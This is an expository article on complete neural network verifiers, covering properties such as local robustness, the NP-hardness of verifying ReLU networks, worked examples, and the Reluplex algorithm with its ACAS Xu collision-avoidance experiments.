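# Complete neural network verifiers: how they work and what they have proved, from Reluplex to VNN-COMP 2026

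## What a neural network verifier proves, and what was hoped for in 2015

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a precise statement about its outputs, and tries to determine whether the statement holds for every input in some region. Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the statement or returns an input that makes it false. The methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs and hardware. Early interest came mostly from avionics, where it is not enough for a network to behave well on average.

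In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces program proofs back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. A proof like that needs a mathematical definition of the right answer. Nobody has such a definition for "this picture shows a cat", which is why people train networks for such tasks. So verifiers prove only particular properties that a good network should have.

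### Networks and properties

In a feedforward network, numbers enter at an input layer and pass through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, with no loops. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias to get its pre-activation value z. It then applies an activation function to z. The most common one in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden ReLU layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b therefore maps the previous layer's vector of values h to ReLU(W·h + b). The output layer usually has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, and the verifier treats them as constants.

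A ReLU is either on (its input z is positive and passes through) or off (its output is zero). If the state of every neuron were fixed, the network would be a linear function of its input, which is easy to check over a region with flat sides. Verification is hard because some neurons are on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

A property has two parts, a region of inputs and a set of constraints on the output. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) express these as a precondition and a postcondition in their survey of the early literature, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*. The property holds for a network f if, for every input x, post(f(x)) is true whenever pre(x) is true. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

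Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. For a classifier that labels a picture of a handwritten digit as a 7, the region contains every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some radius ε, and the output constraint is that the score for 7 stays above the scores for the other nine digits. Robustness became the standard test partly because it requires no knowledge of the task, and partly because networks often fail it, since changes too small for a person to notice can flip the answer.

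Other properties come from the job that the network has to do. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network reads five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and gives a score to each of five advisories, where the lowest score wins. One of their rules says that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory must be "strong right", a turn of 3 degrees per second. Written out as a region, "near and approaching from the left" becomes:

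- a distance between 250 and 400 feet
- a bearing between 0.2 and 0.4 radians to the left of the aircraft's own heading
- an intruder heading within 0.005 radians of directly opposite
- an own speed between 100 and 400 feet per second, and an intruder speed between 0 and 400

The output constraint requires "strong right" to have the lowest of the five scores. A person had to choose all of these numbers. An intruder at 401 feet is outside the region, so a proof of this rule doesn't cover it.

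### What a proof adds to testing

Katz and colleagues point out that earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Because the inputs are continuous, there are always untested encounters between the simulated ones, and a proof covers those too.

A small example shows how much testing can miss. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) trained a network to predict one coordinate of the tip of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. In all 141 training examples the coordinate lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. They considered this range safe and wanted the network never to predict a position outside it. To estimate the network's accuracy, they left out one example at a time, trained on the rest and predicted the missing one. The root mean square error was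 2.4 centimetres and the worst error was 12.3 centimetres, which they call very satisfactory for a network of this kind. These figures suggest that every prediction should stay between about −0.47 and 0.47 metres.

The verifier found joint angles that pushed the prediction beyond the intended limit of 0.35 metres, and others that pushed it beyond 0.55. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres, 64% wider than intended. At one input it found, the network predicted 0.484 metres where a simulator of the arm gave 0.17, more than twice the largest error in the accuracy estimate. Ordinary testing missed this because it measures typical error on inputs like the training data, while the verifier searches the whole region for the worst case.

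### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

Most complete verifiers turn the question round. They look for a counterexample, and the two possible verdicts take their names from logic. SAT, for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists, and the verifier returns it. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property is proved. (This is easy to get backwards. UNSAT is the good news.)

Anyone can check a SAT verdict by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT verdict is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so running the network cannot confirm it, and we have to rely on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier can be sound without being complete, since one that always answers "unknown" never reports a false proof.

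Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. They replace the network with a simpler object that has all of the network's behaviours and perhaps some that the network lacks. If the simpler object satisfies the property, so does the network. If it doesn't, the violation may be spurious, meaning that it occurs only in the simplification, so the tool can't tell whether the network satisfies the property. A complete verifier can always settle the question in principle, but in practice every tool runs under a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches the limit also leaves the question unanswered.

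### A two-neuron example

The following network is small enough to verify by hand, and the later sections apply each method to it:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), for x in [−1, 1]

The network has one input, one hidden layer of two neurons and one output. The property is that f(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x in the interval.

The pre-activation values are z₁ = x and z₂ = x − ½. The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = ½, so there are three cases.

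- For x between −1 and 0 both neurons are off, and f(x) = 0.
- For x between 0 and ½ only the first neuron is on. Then f(x) = x, which climbs from 0 to 0.5.
- For x between ½ and 1 both are on. Then f(x) = x − 2(x − ½) = 1 − x, which falls from 0.5 back to 0.

The graph is flat, then rises linearly to its peak at x = ½ and falls linearly. The exact maximum is 0.5, so the property holds with a margin of 0.1, and the correct verdict is UNSAT. Only three of the two neurons' four on/off patterns can occur, because the fourth would need x to be both below 0 and above ½.

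Suppose the property is instead f(x) ≤ 0.4, which is false, and a tester tries six evenly spaced inputs: −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, so all six tests pass. A complete verifier would answer SAT and return an input such as x = 0.5, where the output is 0.5.

Nobody can draw the graph of a network with hundreds of inputs, so verifiers work with bounds. The pre-activation bounds of a neuron are two numbers l and u that are known to enclose z for every input in the region. A neuron is unstable when l is below 0 and u is above 0, because its ReLU may then be on for some inputs and off for others. In the example, z₁ lies in [−1, 1] and z₂ lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so both neurons are unstable. On the smaller region [0.6, 1], z₁ lies in [0.6, 1] and z₂ in [0.1, 0.5], so both ReLUs are on throughout and the network is the line 1 − x, which has its maximum of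 0.4 at x = 0.6. The number of unstable neurons indicates the difficulty of a problem better than the total number of neurons does, and it depends on the region as well as the network.

### What the 2015 research agenda asked for

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) suggests research to keep AI systems safe and useful. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. They drafted the text with input from people who attended a conference on the future of AI that year. It became the basis of an open letter, which had over 8,000 signatures by 2016 (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

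Russell and colleagues' 2015 article lists verification first among four areas of robustness research, followed by validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system satisfies formal constraints, which answers the question "Did I build the system right?" Other researchers had already checked seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, against a formal specification. Russell and colleagues thought that it should be possible to verify the designs of AI systems in the same way, especially if engineers build them from separate components, so that guarantees about the parts combine into guarantees about the whole.

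They then explain that AI is harder to verify because the correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed and known machine, while AI systems, especially robots, operate in environments that are "at best partially known by the system designer". One way around this is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, without modelling the real world. But a designer who lacks knowledge also tends to let the system learn, which makes verification harder still. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees for learned systems, but Russell and colleagues thought these mostly covered unrealistically simple settings and even there needed far too much data to be meaningful. On neural networks they write only that "some work has been done", citing Pulina and Tacchella among others. They thought much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that "a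 learning agent will learn to satisfy its design criteria in realistic contexts".

That last hope goes beyond anything a neural network verifier attempts, because it concerns the learning process and what that process will produce. A verifier checks a trained network with fixed weights, and its proof no longer applies if someone retrains the network. Pulina and Tacchella found that after they added a single example and retrained, their tool sometimes could not confirm bounds it had proved before.

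The article also gives the general form of a verification theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A system with such a theorem can still fail its users, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible may keep dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. No verifier can fix wrong requirements, since "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check them against. For the longer term, Russell and colleagues hoped that "even very large systems" could have certain safety guarantees, if the theory of combining components succeeded. They saw an obstacle in principle for systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times over, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a powerful formal system from establishing in the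 obvious way that others like it are reliable.

This text gives three ways to judge what has been proved since 2015. The first is the size and kind of system, including how many neurons it has, its architecture, and how close it is to the systems people use. The second is the strength of the property. Robustness around a single picture is a weak claim, a rule for all encounters of a certain type is stronger, and "satisfies its design criteria" is stronger still. The third is whether the guarantee covers behaviour in an environment, as the φ and ψ of the theorem require. The aircraft rule above does not, because it concerns the advisory at one instant and does not cover where the two aircraft will be ten seconds later. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to check that following the advisories avoids collisions.

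### The state of the art before 2017

By these measures, the verifiers available in 2015 would have scored very low. According to Katz and colleagues, the dedicated tools before theirs could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. That figure refers to work by Pulina and Tacchella, whose 2010 robot-arm network had only three hidden neurons. Their proof showed that one output stayed within a range, and it covered a single position calculation, not the arm's movement.

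Their networks used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas later work mostly uses ReLUs. The tool covered the curve with boxes of width p and passed the result to an existing constraint solver. If the solver found no violation, the real network was safe. If it found one, the tool tried the corresponding input on the real network. When the violation was spurious, the tool narrowed the boxes and started again. Narrower boxes took much longer to solve. For one property of the three-neuron network, the solver took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and nearly 27 hours with p = 0.005.

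Lindsey Kuper (2016), writing six years later in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, found the network tiny by the standards of the day. A beginner's tutorial for the machine learning library TensorFlow already used tens or hundreds of neurons per layer and 60,000 training examples, and the leading image classifiers had tens of millions of parameters. Kuper also found the property, that an output stays within a range, a little dull because an engineer can simply clamp the output, and wondered what safety would mean for an image classifier.

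Some researchers had reached larger networks by giving up part of the guarantee. Huang and colleagues analysed an image classifier with about 1.25 million parameters, but their method checked a finite set of points instead of the continuous region, so its proofs held only if those points represented the region faithfully. Bastani and colleagues considered only neighbourhoods so small that every ReLU stayed in one state, which makes the task an easy linear problem. In the two-neuron example, each neighbourhood would have to lie entirely below 0, between 0 and ½, or above ½, because the function bends at 0 and ½.

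## Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard

Verification is an easy linear problem when every ReLU stays in one state, but if n of them can switch, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. With 30 such unstable neurons, a verifier that tried every combination would have to solve more than a billion linear problems. Practical verifiers try to skip most of the combinations, but there are strong theoretical reasons to think that no verifier can do this on every network.

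A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

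A problem that meets the second condition is NP-hard, whether or not it is in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP.

For verification, the yes-or-no question is whether a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues stated in an appendix that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks when the region and the output constraints are lists of linear inequalities. The theorem is true, but their arguments for membership in NP and for NP-hardness each had a gap. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired both.

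### Checking a counterexample quickly

Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate, a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. If a network's only counterexamples had astronomically long decimal expansions, nobody could check one quickly, or even write it down.

Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Fixing this list turns each ReLU into linear constraints. A neuron that is on must have z ≥ 0 and output z, and a neuron that is off must have z ≤ 0 and output 0. Together with the constraints on the input and output, these form a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

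The two-neuron example has four possible lists. Three of the linear programs have solutions, with largest outputs of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the fourth has none. No output exceeds 0.6, so the property holds. If the property were f(x) ≤ 0.4, the list "first on, second off" would be a certificate that it is false.

The missing bound on the digits follows because a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution also has one of modest length. So if the weights are rational, some counterexample is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2022) spell this out in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* and extend the argument from ReLUs to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. They also note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, because that also limits the number of lists to try.

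All of this concerns SAT verdicts. A certificate for UNSAT would have to rule out every list at once, and no known type of certificate for this is always short. The question "does the property hold?" is complete for coNP, the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers have short certificates. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, then in any proof system some true properties of networks have no short proof, so even a verifier that made a perfect choice at every step would sometimes have to produce a very long one.

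### Turning a formula into a network

To prove hardness, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-complete into verification. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are true or false, and clauses that each join three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

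and let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The first clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If all three variables are 0, this equals 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the value is 1. For a negated variable, 1 − a replaces a. The second clause then simplifies to 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which is 0 only when a and b are true and c is false.

If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the translation would be complete, because the formula would be satisfiable exactly when the two clause values could add up to 2. But a region defined by linear inequalities cannot consist of separate points, so the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. Every 3-SAT formula would then look satisfiable, because setting every variable to ½ makes every literal ½, negated or not. The three literals in each clause then add up to 1.5, which gives the clause a value of 1.

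So the network has to force its inputs to be 0 or 1. The two-neuron example can do this. Its function, written slightly differently, is

t(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

Between 0 and 1 it rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0, so t(x) = 0 only at the two ends. (It is also 0 for negative x, so the region has to keep the inputs between 0 and 1.) Subtracting the three values t(a), t(b) and t(c) from the sum of the clauses gives a network with a single output:

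g = 2 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1) − t(a) − t(b) − t(c)

Every term subtracted from 2 is at least 0 in the region, so g can reach 2 only if both clauses are true and all three inputs are 0 or 1.

| a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | t(a) + t(b) + t(c) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

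A verifier asked to prove that g stays below 2 will return a counterexample, which is an assignment that satisfies the formula. The whole cube contains exactly six counterexamples, one for each satisfying assignment. For an unsatisfiable formula, the verifier would prove the property instead.

A 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of 2n + m neurons, which takes almost no time to write down. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and so would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

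### The faulty gadget

Katz and colleagues used the same clause expression. They forced the inputs in another way, choosing a very small number ε and adding, for each variable, a piece of network that computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε).

They required its output to lie between 0 and ε. This condition holds for every x between 0 and 1, although they wrote that it holds only when x is within ε of 0 or of 1. With ε = 0.1, the output is 0.1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.1, stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and rises to 0.1 at x = 1, so it never leaves the permitted range. Setting every variable to ½ therefore passes all the checks, and every formula counts as satisfiable under the printed construction.

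Sälzer and Lange require instead that ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0, which is true only at 0 and 1. This is the original gadget with ε = ½, except that the output must equal ε exactly instead of being at most ε. Sälzer and Lange never doubted the theorem. They add that a longer version of the Reluplex paper, which appeared while theirs was in press, fixed the hardness half slightly differently but still had the gap about the digits.

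### Restrictions that do not help

One might hope that hardness comes from some odd feature of these networks that real ones lack. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard under each of the following restrictions, even when every constraint concerns a single input or a single output:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and one output.
- Every neuron is a ReLU that receives at most two inputs with non-zero weights.
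- All weights and biases come from just three values, −c, 0 and d, where c and d can be any positive rational numbers. The networks in this proof have eight layers and many outputs.

Shrinking the region doesn't remove the hardness either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and one output. They show that deciding whether such a network stays at or below a threshold T throughout a region is coNP-hard, for any fixed T and any fixed region that contains a ball, however small. They describe this case as previously open. Sälzer and Lange had already handled a version of it on the unit cube, so the new part is that the hardness does not depend on the region.

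Their proof starts with a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The problem is to decide whether the vertices can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex. For each edge, it multiplies the edge's weight by the absolute difference between the inputs for the edge's two vertices, and it outputs the sum. Two ReLUs per edge can compute the absolute difference, because |x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Froese and colleagues show that the output is positive for some input only if some division has positive total weight.

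This network has no biases, so halving all its inputs halves its output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases can move the origin to any point in the region. That point then lies on the boundary between on and off for every neuron, so no ball around it, however small, keeps every ReLU in one state. Such a network is very contrived. At an ordinary input to a trained network, most neurons are some distance from switching, so a small enough ball around that input is easy to verify.

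### Few inputs and many neurons

All the constructions so far need many inputs, one for each variable or vertex, but the aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues have only five. With few inputs, most of the 2ⁿ on/off patterns cannot occur, just as one of the four patterns in the two-neuron example cannot. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a flat boundary that cuts the input space in two, and n such cuts divide a d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ pieces. Each further layer of n neurons can cut every piece into about nᵈ smaller ones.

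A verifier can therefore list the pieces and solve a linear program on each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons, this takes time n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. If the numbers of inputs and layers are both fixed, verification takes time polynomial in the number of neurons. Each aircraft network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers of 50, so n^(hd) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far below 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, but still far too large to be practical.

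It would be much better if d appeared only in a separate factor, so that the running time was, for example, 2ᵈ times a fixed polynomial. The 2024 paper left open whether this is possible. Under standard assumptions it is not, even for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, because the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

A sharper result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is that no method solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), so the exponent must grow in proportion to n. Under this hypothesis, the exponent in the running time of verification must grow in proportion to d. For a fixed number of layers, no method can then do much better in the worst case than listing all the pieces.

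The proof shows that a network with only a few inputs can encode a large search. It uses a graph in which each vertex has one of k colours. The problem is to decide whether the graph contains one vertex of each colour such that all k are joined to one another. The network has one input per colour, and each input's value selects a vertex of that colour. Each vertex has a whole-number label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13.

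For each vertex, three ReLUs produce a spike that reaches 1 when the input for the vertex's colour equals the vertex's label. (The spike is a narrower version of the hump in the two-neuron example, with a third neuron that stops it falling below zero.) For each edge, three more ReLUs produce a spike that reaches 1 when the inputs for its endpoints' colours add up to the sum of the endpoints' labels. All these sums differ, so each one identifies a single edge. With three colours, the output can reach 6 if the graph contains the triangle, because three vertex spikes and three edge spikes can all reach 1 at once. Otherwise, the output never exceeds 5.

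If the number of layers is not fixed, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. Froese and colleagues build a network whose early layers extract the digits of the input one at a time. The digits specify which variables of a formula are true, and the later layers check the formula's clauses. The theorem relies on exact arithmetic, because the input may need more digits than a computer normally stores. A real network with one 32-bit input has only about four billion possible input values, so a computer could try them all.

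### Approximate answers

Perhaps the verifier could compute an approximate answer instead. For robustness, it would approximate r₀, the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's decision. An incomplete tool may prove that no change smaller than r alters the decision. The ratio r₀/r measures how far this bound falls below the true minimum.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1))·ln n for every network, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The theorem applies when the size of a change is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the inputs. It does not cover the more common measure, in which each input value may change by at most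 ε.

Froese and colleagues show that it is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs to approximate a network's largest output over a region within any multiplicative factor, even with one hidden layer. A multiplicative guarantee is demanding because it requires getting the sign of the maximum right, and the proof works by making it hard to tell whether the maximum is above zero. But allowing a small additive error instead would not remove the hardness. In the triangle construction, the maximum is either 6 or at most 5, so an estimate with an error below ½ would decide whether the triangle exists.

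### Hard networks and trained networks

These theorems describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every verifier is slow on some networks, but the proofs use networks built by hand to encode a formula or a graph, and they don't imply that training produces similar ones. Weng and colleagues give some evidence that it often doesn't. On small trained networks, their method proved robustness up to a half or a third of the smallest input change that alters the classification, which they computed exactly with Reluplex, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues expected Reluplex to perform poorly in the worst case but found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs in practice.

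A trained network can still be hard to verify if it is shallow, has simple weights or has a small input region. No known complete method avoids exponential growth in general. A particular problem may still be tractable if the network and region leave few neurons unstable, or if good bounds settle most of the cases together.

Networks built from formulas can also be used to test verifiers, without any training that might make the networks easier to verify. The annual verifier competition, VNN-COMP, has a benchmark called sat_relu, whose name suggests that it contains such networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it among the benchmarks that one competing tool entered.

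The organisers note that they generally do not know the correct verdict for a competition problem in advance. If a problem is built from a formula, an ordinary SAT solver can check the verdict by working on the formula directly, without the network. Such problems can therefore expose a verifier that reports false proofs. They can also measure how well a verifier searches when the network has no learned structure to exploit.

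## Reluplex and the satisfiability-based verifiers

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier complete tools could handle. The name is short for "ReLU with simplex". Simplex is a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and Reluplex extends it to handle ReLUs directly. It considers a neuron's on and off states separately only when steps that need less computation have failed.

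### SMT solvers and the simplex method

A SAT solver looks for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true. It sets one variable at a time, works out what follows, and goes back to change an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction. Many practical problems mix this logic with arithmetic, as in "x ≥ 3 or y ≤ x − 1". Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether such a formula has a solution.

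An SMT solver divides the work between two programs. A SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and chooses which ones should hold. A theory solver then checks whether any numbers satisfy all the chosen inequalities together. If none do, the SAT solver has to choose differently. This design is called DPLL(T), where DPLL is a classic search procedure for SAT and T is the theory, in this case linear arithmetic.

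For linear arithmetic, the theory solver usually uses simplex. It stores a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for every variable, along with equations that each give one variable in terms of others, as in y = a + b. An update changes a variable on the right-hand side and recalculates the ones on the left, so the equations always hold. A pivot rearranges an equation, for example into a = y − b, so that simplex can change y directly.

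The current values may violate their bounds. Simplex repairs one violation at a time, and each repair can cause new ones. Once all the values are within their bounds, they are a solution. If y has to rise to reach its lower bound but a and b are already at their upper bounds, there is no solution. With suitable rules for choosing pivots, the process always stops.

A ReLU is not a linear equation. Katz and colleagues observed that having the SAT solver try the combinations of on and off ReLUs leads to exponential growth in practice, so this approach works only for very small networks.

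### Repairing broken ReLUs

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z for the value before the ReLU and h for the value after it. Linear equations tie z to the previous layer and h to the next one. The current values may violate the condition h = ReLU(z) for a while, just as they may violate the bounds. The search repeats these steps:

1. Repair any variable that is outside its bounds, using pivots and updates. If this is impossible, the current case has no solution.
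2. Once all the bounds hold, look for a neuron with h ≠ ReLU(z) and repair it, either by changing h to ReLU(z) or by changing z to h. This may push other variables out of bounds, so return to step 1.
3. If the same neuron has already needed five repairs, split the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0.

Reluplex returns SAT if it finds values that satisfy all the bounds and ReLU conditions at once, and the input values are then a counterexample. It returns UNSAT if every case is impossible. Because repairs could otherwise continue forever, Reluplex limits how many it makes before splitting a neuron. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that a limit of five worked well. Any neuron that keeps needing repair is eventually split, and each remaining case is an ordinary simplex problem.

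The paper illustrates this with a small network that has z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and output y = h₁ + h₂. Katz and colleagues write that its output always equals its input. The printed equations actually compute |x|, but the two agree on the range they test. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, and Reluplex proceeds as follows:

- The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
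- The equation y = h₁ + h₂ now fails, so h₁ rises to 0.5. (The paper adds to each equation an extra variable that must equal 0, so a failed equation counts as a bound violation.)
- Now h₁ is 0.5 but z₁ is still 0, which breaks the first ReLU. Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5.
- To restore z₁ = x, the input x rises to 0.5.
- To restore z₂ = −x, z₂ falls to −0.5. The second ReLU still holds, because h₂ is 0.

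Everything now holds, so the verdict is SAT with x = 0.5. Reluplex never had to split a neuron.

### Deriving bounds and undoing splits

Repairs are good at finding counterexamples, but to prove that none exists, Reluplex relies heavily on deriving tighter bounds. If an equation gives one variable in terms of others, bounds on the others imply bounds on it. Once the bounds allow a neuron only one state, Reluplex no longer needs to split on it.

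The two-neuron example network has z₁ = x, z₂ = x − ½ and y = h₁ − 2h₂, with x between −1 and 1. To prove that the output stays below 0.6, a verifier has to show that no x in this range gives y ≥ 0.6. Suppose it splits on the first neuron.

- If neuron 1 is off, then x ≤ 0, so neuron 2 is off as well and the output is 0. This contradicts y ≥ 0.6.
- If neuron 1 is on, then h₁ = x. Since h₂ is never negative, y is at most x, so x must be at least 0.6. Then z₂ is at least 0.1 and neuron 2 must be on. The output is therefore 1 − x, which reaches 0.6 only if x ≤ 0.4. This contradicts x ≥ 0.6.

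Both cases fail, so the solver returns UNSAT after one split, without trying all four on/off patterns. Bound derivation can avoid even that split. Rearranging the output equation gives h₁ = y + 2h₂, which is at least 0.6, so neuron 1 must be on.

On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive. Deriving bounds takes time, so they did a little of it after every pivot and made a thorough pass over all the equations only once every few thousand pivots.

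When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current case is impossible. Reluplex then identifies which splits caused the contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits but the contradiction follows from the first five, it can undo the last three together, because changing them would not remove the contradiction. This is a simple form of conflict analysis, which SAT solvers use routinely.

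Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors, because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds its equations from the originals if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the verdicts but doesn't guarantee soundness.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

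All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer design, and its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises on horizontal turns. Its developers calculated advisories in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. They explored replacing the table with a neural network, and later with 45 small ones that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

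The table takes seven inputs. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and another is the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, for which the developers chose nine values. Each network handles one of the 45 combinations of these two inputs and takes the other five inputs itself. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak and strong turns to the left and right. A weak turn is half as fast as a strong one.

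Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and the optimisation program Gurobi, for which they used a mixed-integer encoding of the ReLUs. They ran eight simple queries on two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Each query tested whether some output could reach a given value.

| Solver | Queries solved | Times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | |
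| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 |

Gurobi was fast when it could avoid splitting into cases, but otherwise ran out of time. The SMT solvers had no direct support for ReLUs. They also used exact arithmetic, which is more reliable but slower, and this accounts for part of their disadvantage. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison tested only how well the programs find inputs, not whether they can prove that none exist.

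The main experiment covered ten properties, some of them on many networks. The times and splits in each row are totals over all the networks in that row.

| Property | Verdict | Time (seconds) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 394,517 for the 41 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved on 1 | 463 | 88,388 |
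| | false on 35 | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved on 1 | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 | 180,288 | 548,496 |
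| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out on 1 | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | false on 1 | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved on 1 | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 | 19,944 | 88,520 |

Of the 171 problems, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. Proofs took an average of about five minutes for property 4 and about two hours and 40 minutes for property 1, while the single proof of property 6 took 50 hours. Later verifiers are much faster. Reluplex's searches were tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns of 300 neurons. It made about 37,000 splits per network for property 1, and the average maximum depth of nested splits was at most 69 for every property.

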